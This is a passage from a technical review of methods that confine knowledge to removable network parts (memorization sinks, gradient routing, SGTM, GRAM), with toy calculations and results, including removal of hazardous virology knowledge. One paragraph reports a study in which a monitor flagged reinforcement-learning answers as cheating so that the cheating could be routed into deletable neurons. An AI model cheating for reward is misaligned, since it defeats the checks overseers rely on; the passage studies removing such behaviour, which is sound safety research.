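*Memorization Sinks* applies the same idea to text. In its 344-million-weight model, 70 percent of the MLP neurons in each layer are always on, and the other 30 percent form a pool of sinks. Each sequence's identifier switches on 30 percent of the pool by default. Of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, about 2,870 are always on and about 1,230 are sinks, of which about 370 are on for any one sequence. Since there are far more sequences than sinks, many sequences share each sink, but each sequence has its own combination of them.

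Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended this to whole sources and called their models NULLs. A source can be a document, a publisher's output or a group of texts on one topic. In their main experiment, they trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were active for each article.

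The article's title seeds a pseudo-random number generator, so the same title always produces the same mask without the model having to store 6 million masks. Related articles get unrelated masks, and two articles share on average 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks. Each MLP needs one extra operation, which multiplies the neurons' outputs by the mask.

After training, *Memorization Sinks* switches off the whole pool of sinks, while NULLs can keep using sinks by switching on those of the source whose text is most similar to the prompt. To make the model forget an article, the operator blocks that article's mask. In the experiments, the model then used the sinks of the next most similar article. Facts that appeared in several articles mostly survived, while those found only in the blocked article mostly disappeared, much as in a model retrained without it.

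Blocking a mask leaves the weights in place, so it is not ablation. Ghosal and colleagues note that an operator can also set the sinks' weights to zero permanently. But articles share the pool of sinks, so each such deletion removes 1.25 percent of it, and 55 deletions of unrelated articles would remove about half, including about half of each remaining article's own sinks. Permanent deletion is therefore practical for occasional requests but not for thousands, unless the pool is much larger.

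### Why knowledge settles in the sinks

In both methods, the shared neurons can memorize a document, since they are on and learning whenever it comes up. But between its appearances, training on other documents partly overwrites what the network has learned about it. Shared neurons are exposed to this overwriting at every step, while a sink is exposed only when another document uses it.

A model with two units shows the effect. Let a be the contribution of a shared unit to some fact and d the contribution of a sink, and let 1 be the right total. Each time the document appears, both units learn at the same speed and gain g(1 − a − d). Between appearances, other data erode a by a fraction e_a and d by a fraction e_d. The contributions stop changing when gains equal losses:

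g(1 − a − d) = e_a · a = e_d · d,

and therefore

a : d = e_d : e_a.

A sink that erodes a tenth as fast as the shared unit ends up holding ten times as much. The equation is the same as in the toy model of dropout, with e/g in place of the penalty c, so erosion by other data has the same effect on a unit as a higher drop rate.

Randomly dropping the sink on its own document makes it erode faster. If the sink survives with probability q and the network rescales the sink's output as usual, dropout adds g(1 − q)/q to the erosion rate. The table uses g = 0.1.

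| Erosion of a | Erosion of d | d missing on its own document | a | d | Loss intact | Loss without d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | never | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.007 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | never | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.002 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | half the time | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

In the first row, deleting the sink removes most of the fact. With equal erosion, the units share the fact equally, so deleting one removes only half of it. In the last row, random dropping has moved the fact into the shared unit, so deleting the sink removes little of it. To hold a fact, a sink should be reliably on for the data that teach it and mostly off for everything else, and uniform dropout meets neither condition.

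General knowledge, by contrast, ends up mostly in the shared neurons. If thousands of documents support the same fact, the shared neurons learn it from all of them, while each sink learns it only from the few documents that use that sink. The shared neurons therefore learn the fact first and leave little error for the sinks to correct.

### Evidence for this mechanism

*Memorization Sinks* shows the erosion directly in a model trained with one sequence repeated every 40 steps. Under standard training, the loss on that sequence fell each time it appeared and rose again in between. With sinks, the swings later in training were smaller and the loss stayed lower. In the main experiment with repeated stories, the loss measured with the sinks turned off began to rise again late in training, apparently because the shared neurons had memorized some of the stories at first and then lost them.

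The paper also proves bounds on the process in a simplified network. Forgetting grows with the number of training steps on other data and with how similar the neurons' activity on that data is to their activity on the memorized example. For sinks, the bound depends on the product of the number of these steps and the fraction of other sequences on which the sinks are active.

In these bounds, each step on other data removes a roughly constant amount rather than a fraction of what is left, which would make the separation sharper than in the two-unit model. Once the sink holds most of the fact, the remaining error is small, so each appearance of the fact adds little. If that gain still offsets the sink's losses but not the shared unit's, the shared unit's portion of the fact shrinks to zero. Ghosal and colleagues explain NULLs similarly: the sinks fit a fact first, and whatever has leaked into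 the shared neurons then decays.

### How large the sinks should be, and how often on

A smaller activation ratio erodes each sink less, but in a real layer it also leaves fewer sinks on for each document. The two-unit model omits this second effect, so it might suggest that sinks should be on as rarely as possible. In an extended version with many units of each kind, the two effects cancel exactly if a sink's erosion is proportional to the activation ratio. The share of a fact held in sinks then depends only on the size of the sink pool relative to the number of shared neurons. That share would be 30 percent for the model in *Memorization Sinks* and 94 percent for NULLs.

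This is roughly consistent with the experiments. *Memorization Sinks* tried activation ratios from 0.1 to 0.7 and found that the choice generally made little difference, with 0.3 working best. But isolation broke down at 0.7, which the extended model doesn't predict. The researchers suspect that sinks active this often are not protected enough from other data. The figure of 30 percent also seems too low, since deleting the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. The sharper separation under constant erosion could explain both discrepancies, because it would take longer to develop when sinks erode almost as fast as shared neurons.

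Ghosal and colleagues varied the sinks in NULLs using a quarter of Wikipedia. They measured knowledge with a truth ratio, which divides the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer to a fill-in-the-blank question by the average for plausible wrong answers. A ratio above 1 means the model favours the correct answer.

One set of runs varied the size of the pool while keeping the number of sinks per article fixed. With a smaller pool, articles overlapped more, the models learned less about each article as measured with its sinks on, and slightly more of its content leaked into the shared neurons. Another set kept the overlap fixed and gave each article more sinks, which also enlarged the pool. The average truth ratio with the sinks on rose from about 1 with 50 sinks to about 5.8 with 250, with no consistent change when the sinks were off. Within this range, adding sinks mainly increased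 how much the model could learn about an article rather than how much remained after removal.

*Memorization Sinks* isolated repeated stories at every model size tested, but this harmed performance on new stories more in smaller models.

### Errors in the identifier

A wrong identifier switches on the wrong sinks, which has much the same effect as dropping the right ones at random. In the two-unit model with erosion rates of 0.10 and 0.01, a sink that is always on for its own document holds ten times as much as the shared unit. It holds nearly five times as much if it is missing 10 percent of the time, and slightly less than the shared unit if it is missing half the time.

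This fits the results in *Memorization Sinks*, where isolation was weaker when half of a story's repetitions had scrambled identifiers, but errors in up to 10 percent of the repetitions did little harm. This matters in practice because copies of a text on the web often differ slightly. The paper's larger experiments computed each identifier from a document's exact tokens, so a copy with one changed word would get different sinks.

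The choice of identifiers also limits what a developer can remove later. If every virology paper has its own identifier, its sinks store what is specific to that paper, while the neurons that are always on store what many papers share. Deleting all the sinks could then remove the details of individual papers but leave the model's general knowledge of virology intact. To make that general knowledge removable, the papers need a common identifier. Ghosal and colleagues tried something like this on a small scale by treating the seven Harry Potter books as one source and sorting the rest of the training text into 5,000 groups by topic. But they note that removing material that doesn't match a source defined before training remains an open problem.

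## How does blocking gradients keep a capability in designated components?

Dropout and memorization sinks determine which components take part in the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction. Gradient routing instead intervenes in the backward pass, when the training algorithm calculates the gradients and updates the weights. Every component can help predict a sentence about viruses, but training on that sentence updates only the designated components.

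Suppose an ordinary unit and a designated unit contribute a and d to some fact, and the correct sum is 1. Both contributions start at zero and learn at the same speed. Ordinary training brings each to 0.5, and uniform dropout at a rate of 0.5 brings each to 1/3. If gradient routing blocks the updates to a, then a stays at 0 and d grows to 1, so deleting the designated unit removes the whole fact. The ordinary unit never learns the fact, unlike shared neurons in a network with sinks, which can learn a fact and later lose it.

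### The routed derivative

A network is a series of small calculations, or nodes, each of which passes its output to others. Backpropagation finds the derivative D(v) for each node v, which is how fast the loss changes as v's output changes. It does this by looking at every node u that uses v's output, multiplying D(u) by how sensitive u is to v, and adding up the results. Cloud and colleagues put one extra factor into each term:

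D(v) = Σ α(v,u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v.

The user chooses α for each connection and each training example. If α is 1 everywhere, the algorithm is ordinary backpropagation. A value of 0 blocks the gradient, a value between 0 and 1 weakens it, and a negative value reverses it. If two nodes use v's output and contribute 3 and 2 to its derivative, D(v) is normally 5, but setting α to 0 on the second connection makes it 3. The change also affects the nodes before v, because the algorithm uses D(v) to calculate their derivatives.

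Nobody sets a separate α for every connection and example. Cloud and colleagues use one mask for each category of data and apply it in a few layers, which adds very little computation. In code, the mask m takes a single line:

x = m · act + (1 − m) · detach(act)

"act" is a layer's output, and "detach" returns the same numbers but makes the backward pass treat them as constants. The two terms always add up to act, so the mask m doesn't change the prediction. Gradients pass through where m is 1 and stop where it is 0.

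### A split autoencoder

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an MNIST autoencoder whose encoder turned each image of a digit into 32 numbers. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the top 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16.

To check the split, the researchers trained two extra decoders, called certificates, each on one half of the code, without changing the encoder. If the main decoder can reconstruct a 3 but the bottom-half certificate cannot, the bottom half probably lacks the information, or at least doesn't hold it in a form such a decoder can learn to use.

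The main version also penalized both the size of the 32 numbers and correlations between the two halves. The table shows the bottom-half certificate's average error per pixel.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on digits 0–4 | Error on digits 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing only, with a separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
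| Neither, on digits 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the certificate produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so the split worked. The last row shows why the split needed the penalties. An encoder trained without 0s or 3s still produced a code from which a decoder could reconstruct them, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Blocking updates cannot keep a capability out of a component if the component learns the same features from the permitted data. The penalties help by discouraging unneeded information in each half.

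Cloud and colleagues call this separation of digits "unnatural" and note that the results were less clear-cut with other settings. They also split the code of a classifier for 100 kinds of image. The split worked too, but accuracy fell significantly. Brief follow-up tests suggested that the routing caused the drop, not the penalty.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

For language models, Cloud and colleagues used a three-step procedure:

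1. Expand: add new, randomly initialised neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the whole network from scratch. On selected tokens in forget data, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, possibly to below zero. Retain data update everything as usual.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

They tested it on a model with 28 million weights and 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget data were the 20 percent of stories that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five of the model's eight layers.

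Routing was stronger for tokens that were more common in the forget stories than in the others. Each token's gradient in the original neurons was multiplied by a factor α. For "tree", α was −0.75, so each occurrence pushed those neurons away from predicting it. For "the", which is common in both sets of stories, α was close to 1. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories as in the others, and its α works out at about 0.27.

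The experiment compared this procedure with data filtering, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and DEMix plus ablation. RMU fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of forget data. DEMix plus ablation gives each layer one MLP for retain data and another for forget data, runs only one of them on each story, and deletes the forget MLPs after training.

When some forget stories had no label, every method treated them as retain data. Expand, Route, Ablate then raised the forget loss more than any alternative, including filtering, and its advantage remained after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forget stories. Deleting DEMix's forget MLPs lowered the forget loss unless every forget story had a label. The retain MLPs had learned from the unlabelled forget stories and from the much larger set of retain stories.

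With complete labels, gradient routing had no such advantage. RMU produced the highest forget loss at first, but retraining undid most of it. Filtering resisted retraining best. Expand, Route, Ablate caused general damage, which grew with the amount of data routed. Once the researchers corrected for that damage, the method did about as well as RMU after retraining. Applying RMU on top of Expand, Route, Ablate gave more resistance to retraining than either method alone.

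A control model had the same extra neurons and went through the same deletion and repair, but without routing. Deleting its extra neurons made almost no difference, so the forgetting came from the routing and not simply from the loss of 320 neurons.

The experiment with 0.7 billion weights and twenty virology tokens used a simpler version. Cloud and colleagues designated the first 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers and set α in the other neurons of those layers to −0.00000005, which practically blocks the gradient. They routed only the twenty tokens, which included "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine". The effect still reached other words. The increase in virology loss that remained after retraining was 0.182 with the routed tokens included and 0.171 without them.

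The increase on general web text was much smaller, at 0.032, but the comparison is unfair because the repair used 4,096 sequences of general text, while the retraining used only two virology examples. More virology examples might have narrowed the gap.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues modified the method into Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It designates some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. A designated head includes the weights that read from the residual stream and those that write to it, and a designated neuron includes its incoming and outgoing weights. In their Wikipedia model, each layer has one designated head out of 32 and 64 designated neurons out of 4,096, which together hold about 2 percent of the layer's weights.

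All other weights belong to the rest of the network. These normally include the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. In the experiment on removing Spanish, however, training on either language updated the embeddings, because Spanish has many tokens that English lacks.

Three rules determine what happens in a training step:

| Data | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
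| Labelled as forget | The whole network runs | Designated only |
| Labelled as retain | Designated parameters are set to zero | The rest only |
| Unlabelled | The whole network runs | All |

The second rule prepares the rest of the network for the deletion. On retain data, SGTM therefore works like dropout that always removes the same components.

"Unlabelled" is a slightly misleading name for the third group. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) call it "route-unchanged" in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, for which they trained six Wikipedia models using SGTM for different fractions of the training steps. As in the original experiment, the group contained a random 90 percent of the articles not classified as biology, and the other 10 percent served as labelled retain data, so most training steps are ordinary.

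### Parameter gradients and activation gradients

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, which are the outputs of neurons and layers. SGTM instead computes all gradients normally, then discards the updates to the parameters that should not learn. A small calculation can illustrate the two reasons Shilov and colleagues give for this change.

Suppose an early designated component writes x = 1 to the residual stream. A later, ordinary neuron reads it, computes h = 2x, and adds v·h to the stream with an outgoing weight of v = −1. The output is

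y = x + v·h = 1 − 2 = −1.

Suppose the correct output is 0, the current output y is −1, and the loss is ½y². The derivative of the loss with respect to y is then −1. On a forget example, only the designated component should learn.

Activation masking blocks the gradient at h, which protects the neuron's incoming weight but not its outgoing weight v. The derivative for v is the error at the output times the value of h, or −1 · h = −2, and the mask changes neither factor. The ordinary neuron therefore still learns from the forget example. In the method of Cloud and colleagues, layers without a mask learn from all data, which causes further leakage.

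The block also gives the designated component a wrong gradient. Because the later neuron overcorrects, raising x lowers y, so the component should reduce x to raise y. With the path through h blocked, the gradient includes only x's direct effect on y, so the update raises x and makes the error worse. The reversed sign is an extreme case, but blocking any path that contributes to the gradient will distort the updates to earlier components.

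Parameter masking avoids both problems. The backward pass includes the path through h, so the designated component receives the correct gradient and reduces x. The algorithm also calculates updates for both of the ordinary neuron's weights but discards them.

Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods on Wikipedia, using the same designated components for both. The model trained with activation-gradient masking ended with losses that a model trained without the biology articles had reached about 20 percent of the way through its own training. SGTM was much more efficient and gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention.

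They also tried setting the ordinary parameters to zero in the forward pass on biology text, which they compare to data-dependent dropout. This version too did worse than SGTM, probably because the small designated part then has to predict whole sentences alone, including their grammar. When the whole network runs, the designated part only has to add what the other parameters don't provide.

### Three examples in SGTM

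Suppose a network trains under these rules on one example at a time. At first, its ordinary components contribute 0.10 to virology and 0.70 to recipes, and its designated components contribute 0.60 to virology and 0.10 to recipes. The correct total is again 1 for each subject, and each contribution that is allowed to change grows by a tenth of the error.

| Example | Prediction | Error | Ordinary contribution | Designated contribution |
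|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, labelled forget | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 | 0.30 | stays at 0.10 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Recipe, labelled retain | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.73 | stays at 0.10 |
| Virology, unlabelled | 0.10 + 0.63 = 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.127 | 0.63 → 0.657 |

On the labelled virology sentence, both parts contribute to the prediction and get a gradient, but SGTM discards the ordinary part's update. On the recipe, the designated part is off, so its 0.10 doesn't count and the ordinary part has to make up the whole shortfall.

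Nothing stops the ordinary part from learning from the unlabelled virology sentence, and it gains 0.027. If the designated part had been off, the error would have been 0.90 and the ordinary part would have gained 0.09, more than three times as much. The ordinary part learns less when the designated part is on because the designated part already makes most of the prediction.

### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues suggest that absorption happens in three steps. Training on labelled forget data creates features in the designated components. Those features then contribute to predictions on related unlabelled data, which reduces the error. With less error to correct, the network doesn't learn the same features elsewhere.

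With the two units from the start of the section, it is possible to calculate how much leaks. If a share p of the forget examples is unlabelled and mixed evenly with the labelled ones, the designated unit learns from all of them and the ordinary unit from only a share p. Their contributions end up in the ratio a : d = p : 1, so

a = p / (1 + p).

If a fifth of the examples are unlabelled, the ordinary unit ends up with 0.17, and deleting the designated unit raises the loss to 0.69. Filtering removes only the labelled examples, so with enough training the ordinary unit learns the whole fact from the remaining fifth, and the loss is 0. If half the examples are unlabelled, the loss after deletion is 0.44 with routing and still 0 with filtering.

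This would explain why DEMix failed in the story experiment. Its forget MLPs were switched off on unlabelled forget stories, so they could not reduce the error on those stories, and the retain MLPs learned the same material.

Routing a single word can also affect related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the token "California" to one of the numbers in the residual stream. "California" was the token the model associated most strongly with that number, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento were also among the top tokens, though none of them had been routed. Changing that number while the model was writing made it write about California.

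Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in the gradients themselves. They took a model trained with SGTM on correctly labelled English and Spanish stories, ran new stories through it with no masking, and measured

relative gradient norm = (size of the gradient) / (size of the parameters)

for each part. They divided by the size of the parameters because the designated part is so much smaller than the rest. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the designated part than in the rest, and English stories did the reverse. The designated part also had much larger gradients on Spanish than on English. The rest of the network, however, had only slightly smaller gradients on Spanish than on English.

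That last result is hard to reconcile with the absorption account, since it suggests that unlabelled Spanish could still change the rest of the network a good deal. But in other tests, leaving up to 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled did little to weaken removal. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the size of a gradient doesn't fully describe what the network learns from an update, and that its direction probably matters too.

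Measuring gradients relative to parameter size can also be misleading. Suppose the designated parameters have a size of 1 and the others a size of 6, with relative gradients of 0.02 and 0.005. The designated part changes four times as much for its size, but the actual gradients are 0.02 and 0.03, so the rest of the network has the larger gradient.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, later applied gradient routing to already trained models with up to 32 billion weights to remove unwanted behaviour. They did not find the same pattern in exploratory tests, where gradient norms did not differ strongly between the designated parameters and the others, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

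Ward and colleagues distinguish two ways the designated part could protect the rest of the network. It could make an unlabelled example easier to predict, which shrinks every update, or it could take a larger share of each update. They call only the second "absorption", whereas Cloud and colleagues rely largely on the first in their account. In the two-unit model, both units always receive equal updates on unlabelled data, so the protection comes entirely from smaller errors. The gradient norms of the two units would be equal there, which means the lack of a clear separation between the parts' norms doesn't rule out protection.

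Two other experiments are consistent with absorption. Wybitul and colleagues found that as they used SGTM for more of the training, the model's internal representations of biology moved away from those of unrelated subjects. Representations of articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment did too, about a quarter to a third as far. The researchers suspect absorption because these articles contain unlabelled biology. Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels from their training data and kept all the designated modules active on unlabelled text. Deleting a module then removed its capability far more thoroughly than filtering did.

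The evidence that routing copes with missing labels is thus better than the evidence about how it does so.

### No pressure to compensate

When uniform dropout switches off a designated component on a virology sentence, the other components learn to compensate. SGTM keeps the designated components on for every labelled virology sentence and blocks the gradients to the other components, so they cannot learn from it. It switches the designated components off on retain data, such as recipes, but this trains the other components to handle only that data without them.

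Adding uniform dropout to SGTM would probably weaken this protection on unlabelled forget data, because each step that drops the designated components would be like the case above in which the ordinary part gained 0.09 instead of 0.027. It should do little harm on labelled forget data, since the mask still blocks the other components' updates.

The block can be partial. Roland and colleagues sometimes let data for a designated module update the general weights too, with a probability of 0.3 in their experiment on children's stories and 0.5 in their model with 800 million weights. A higher probability makes the model better at the specialised subject but isolates the capability less. By the two-unit formula, a probability of 0.5 would leave a third of the capability in the general weights. Removing the modules came closer to matching data filtering than that figure suggests, perhaps because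 general text, which made up nearly all the training data, overwrote some of the capability that had leaked into the general weights.

The lack of pressure becomes a drawback if the rest of the network already has the capability. In the two-unit model, if a is 1 when routing begins, no error remains, so the designated unit d learns nothing and deleting it removes nothing. *Beyond Data Filtering* avoids this by routing from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead added removable parts to an already trained model and then applied SGTM's masking rule. After those parts were deleted, the model still scored 68.4 percent on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing would give 25 percent. The mask had kept new hazardous data out of the original parts but had not removed the hazardous knowledge already there.

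## Why must the rest of the network still learn to do without the deleted part?

Gradient routing can confine a capability to designated components and still leave a network that works badly once those components are deleted. *Memorization Sinks* reports this problem in an early attempt that blocked gradients, before the switch to sinks.

They used the same 344-million-weight model and the same mix of children's stories, 100 of which appeared many times. They divided the neurons in every MLP layer into memorization neurons, which only the repeated stories could update, and generalization neurons, which only the other stories could update. Every neuron still took part in every prediction.

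The model learned slowly, and even with all its neurons in place, its loss on new stories was clearly higher than after standard training. The researchers attribute this to the generalization neurons learning nothing from the repeated stories. In this setting, training on those stories does help a model predict new ones.

Deleting the memorization neurons then raised the loss on new stories further, and this increase grew as training went on. The model's performance on ordinary stories had come to depend on those neurons, even though training on ordinary stories had never updated them.

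The comparison is a little unfair to gradient masking, because the researchers tuned it using the loss with all neurons in place but tuned sinks using the loss after deletion. Better tuning might have reduced the damage from deletion, but the difference in tuning wouldn't explain why the model trained with gradient masking was already worse before deletion.

### How co-adaptation gets past the mask

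A gradient mask determines which weights change, but the size and direction of each change still depend on the error of the whole network, including the parts the mask protects.

Suppose a designated unit has learned about virology. Virology papers and recipes share much of their English, so the unit also adds 0.3 to the answer on recipes, where the correct total is 1. Training on recipes never updates that unit, so the 0.3 stays, and the ordinary unit learns only the remaining 0.7. Deleting the designated unit then lowers the answer on recipes to 0.7, which gives a squared-error loss of 0.09. If the network had never seen virology, the ordinary unit would have learned the full 1.

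This can happen even when the designated unit is unhelpful. If it adds −0.3 on recipes, the ordinary unit grows to 1.3 to compensate, and deleting the designated unit leaves the output 0.3 too high.

The damage also grows with training, although the designated unit never changes. If each recipe removes a tenth of the remaining error, then after n recipes the ordinary unit falls short of its counterpart in the filtered network by

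0.3 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This is 0.03 after one recipe, 0.12 after five and 0.26 after twenty, and it levels off at 0.3.

*Memorization Sinks* proves a version of this for a two-layer linear network with a fixed first layer. The memorized example appears once and updates only the memorization weights. After that, N steps on other examples update only the generalization weights. Let f_del be this network without its memorization weights, and f̂ a network that saw the same examples in the same order except for the memorized one. For an input x, the theorem states that

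‖f_del(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≥ N · γ · (1 − γ)ᴺ · c² · ‖x‖,

where γ is the learning rate and c is the smallest similarity between any two examples, which has to be positive. The proof follows the updates one at a time. Each ordinary example adds a term to the generalization weights that offsets whatever the memorization neurons output on that example. After the deletion, these corrections remain, but there is nothing left for them to correct.

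The paper summarises the bound as growing in proportion to N, which is true only early on. At γ = 0.1, the factor Nγ(1 − γ)ᴺ peaks at about 0.35 after ten steps and falls to 0.03 after fifty. Since the bound is only a lower limit, its decline doesn't mean that the real difference shrinks, and in the example with two units the difference never shrinks. But the evidence that the harm keeps growing over a long training run comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

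### Practice on retain data only

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which units come to depend on each other, and it would help here too. If the designated unit is sometimes missing during training on recipes, the ordinary unit has to learn to answer without it. But sometimes removing the designated unit during training on virology would teach the ordinary unit virology, which is meant to stay in the designated unit.

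Suppose dropout removes the designated unit at random and no gradients are blocked. When that unit is missing, the error pushes the ordinary unit towards 1. When it is present, the two only have to add up to 1. Both conditions hold only if the ordinary unit contributes 1 and the designated unit contributes 0, and training eventually reaches this result even if dropout is rare. The developer wants this for recipes, but for virology it means that deleting the designated unit would not remove the capability.

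The table gives the loss after the two units are trained for a long time under each of several rules. "Blocking" means that virology data cannot update the ordinary unit.

| Designated unit during training | Recipe loss, intact | Recipe loss after deletion | Virology loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on, never learns from recipes, with blocking | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Off at random on both subjects, without blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
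| Off on every recipe, with blocking | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| Off on some recipes and learning from the rest, with blocking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For a clean removal, the network must tolerate the deletion on retain data but not on forget data. Uniform dropout trains this tolerance on all data, so the network also tolerates the deletion on forget data. Under strict gradient masking, the network doesn't tolerate the deletion even on retain data. Only the last rule in the table produces both a good intact model and a clean removal. If the designated unit is off on every recipe, it never learns to keep its 0.3 out of the answer, and the intact network overshoots.

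Methods that work reasonably well all give the rest of the network some training without the deleted part, either before or after the deletion. Shilov and colleagues set the designated parameters to zero when training on labelled retain data, and each memorization sink is off for most training sequences. In Expand, Route, Ablate, a brief round of fine-tuning after the deletion repairs the damage.

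Ward and colleagues tested what happens when the network doesn't practice working without the deleted part. They added two small sets of neurons to each MLP layer of an already trained model, one to keep and one to delete, and then trained the model with rewards for successful answers. When a monitor flagged an answer as cheating, only the deletable set learned from it; otherwise both sets learned. To give the rest of the network practice, they switched off the deletable set during part of the training.

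When the researchers didn't train the rest of the network to work without the deleted neurons, performance on the intended task after deletion fell to nearly zero in two of six toy environments, and below that of the original model in a third. A likely reason is that both sets of neurons learn from honest answers, so some of the wanted skill can end up in the neurons that are later deleted. In a larger test with an 8-billion-weight model solving arithmetic puzzles, omitting this training made no significant difference. How much a network needs it evidently depends on the task or the model.

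### GRAM

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues presented GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method with an adjustable setting for each half of the requirement. They describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied the method to its production models.

GRAM replaces each MLP layer with a large core MLP and several small auxiliary modules, one for each removable subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

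h_out = Σ m_i · E_i(h_in).

E₁ is the core MLP, and m₁ is always 1. For each module, m_i is 1 (on) or 0 (off). The training data's label determines which modules are on, whereas in a mixture-of-experts model a learned router selects them for each token. Attention, embeddings and everything else outside the modules count as core. In the version for children's stories, the core MLP has 1,856 neurons per layer and each of the four modules has 192, so the core and one module together are as wide as the standard model's MLP.

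Each training batch follows one of two rules:

| Batch | Parts that are on | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Core data | The core and, with probability p_cr, one random module | All parts that are on |
| Auxiliary data, such as virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core with probability p_as |

The probability p_cr is called *core robustness*, and p_as is called *auxiliary spread*. With p_cr = 0.5 and four modules, any given module is on for one core batch in eight. With p_as = 0.3, the core learns from three virology batches in ten. The core therefore gets plenty of practice on general text without the virology module, but the module is always on for text labelled as virology.

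GRAM's results were sensitive to how these rules were implemented. Training usually sums the gradients of several small batches before it updates the weights. In Roland and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, all the small batches in an update followed the same rule for models below 5 billion weights. In other runs, including those on children's stories, they mixed core and auxiliary batches within each update and added code to ensure that each batch changed only the weights it was supposed to. In a single run with 200 million weights, mixing greatly improved performance on retained subjects and left forgetting almost unchanged. They suspect that mixing matters for GRAM because its modules also train on core data, but they have not confirmed this.

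### Varying core robustness

Roland and colleagues varied both probabilities on Simple Stories, a collection of 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had modules of their own, and the other 44 formed the core data. The model had 26 million weights, and the results are averages over three runs.

They report performance as a *compute ratio*. A model with a ratio of 0.79 predicts as well as a standard model, trained on all the data, did 79 percent of the way through its training. Because loss falls slowly late in training, a small difference in loss produces a large difference in the ratio. If loss were proportional to training length raised to the power −0.1, for instance, a ratio of 0.79 would correspond to a loss only 2.4 percent higher than the standard model's final loss.

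With core robustness at 0, no module is ever on for core data. Performance on core stories was then 0.98 with all modules deleted, but only 0.87 with one active. The core had learned to work without the modules, but the modules had never learned to avoid interfering with core stories. This is the overshoot in the table of training rules, where the designated unit is off on every recipe.

Between 0.4 and 0.8, the two configurations both scored roughly 0.93. At 1, at least one module was on for every core batch, so the core never trained alone. Performance with all modules deleted dropped to 0.79, as expected from co-adaptation.

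In the two-unit example, an intermediate setting does no harm, but here it lowered the score of the core alone from 0.98 to 0.93. Perhaps a module cannot be completely inactive on general text and still work on its own topic, because the same neurons process both. Roland and colleagues attribute the harm at high settings to interference from randomly active modules, which fits this explanation.

The practice also weakened the modules. As core robustness rose from 0 to 1, performance on retained topics fell from 1.05 to 0.92. Isolation did not get worse, since the score on forgotten topics fell from 0.77 to 0.71, and from 0.90 to 0.83 after a relearning test, although general damage to the core probably accounts for some of these drops at the highest setting.

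If practice does train modules to contribute little on other subjects, it might also help explain a result that surprised Roland and colleagues. With full labelling, training never turns on all four modules at once, yet doing so in their larger model hardly affected performance on retained subjects. They don't have a clear explanation.

### Varying auxiliary spread

In the other sweep, Roland and colleagues kept core robustness at 0.5 and varied how often the auxiliary stories updated the core. The table lists compute ratios and includes models trained on filtered data for comparison. In the relearning test, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 stories from each forgotten topic.

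| Model | Core | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, auxiliary spread 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, auxiliary spread 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Every score rises with the spread. When auxiliary stories can update the core, it becomes better at stories in general, which also helps the modules that build on it. But the core also learns the topics that deletion is meant to remove. At a spread of 1, performance on those topics recovers in the relearning test almost to the level of a model trained on everything.

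A spread of 0 is not ideal either. The score on forgotten topics is 0.69, below the filtered models' 0.78, but part of that gap probably reflects a weaker model rather than more thorough forgetting, because the core score is also lower, at 0.90 compared with 0.96. Roland and colleagues recommend a spread of 0.3 to 0.5 and a core robustness of 0.2 to 0.5.

### Does blocking gradients starve the shared weights?

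Two research groups disagree about whether to block gradients at all. Ghosal and colleagues, who developed memorization sinks, object that blocking gradients eliminates joint learning, because different sources of data update completely separate weights. The other group, whose papers from the original work on gradient routing to GRAM share Alex Cloud as an author, treats blocking as a way to get isolation. Roland and colleagues call blocking a simple but potentially important difference between GRAM and memorization sinks, whose shared neurons learn from every document.

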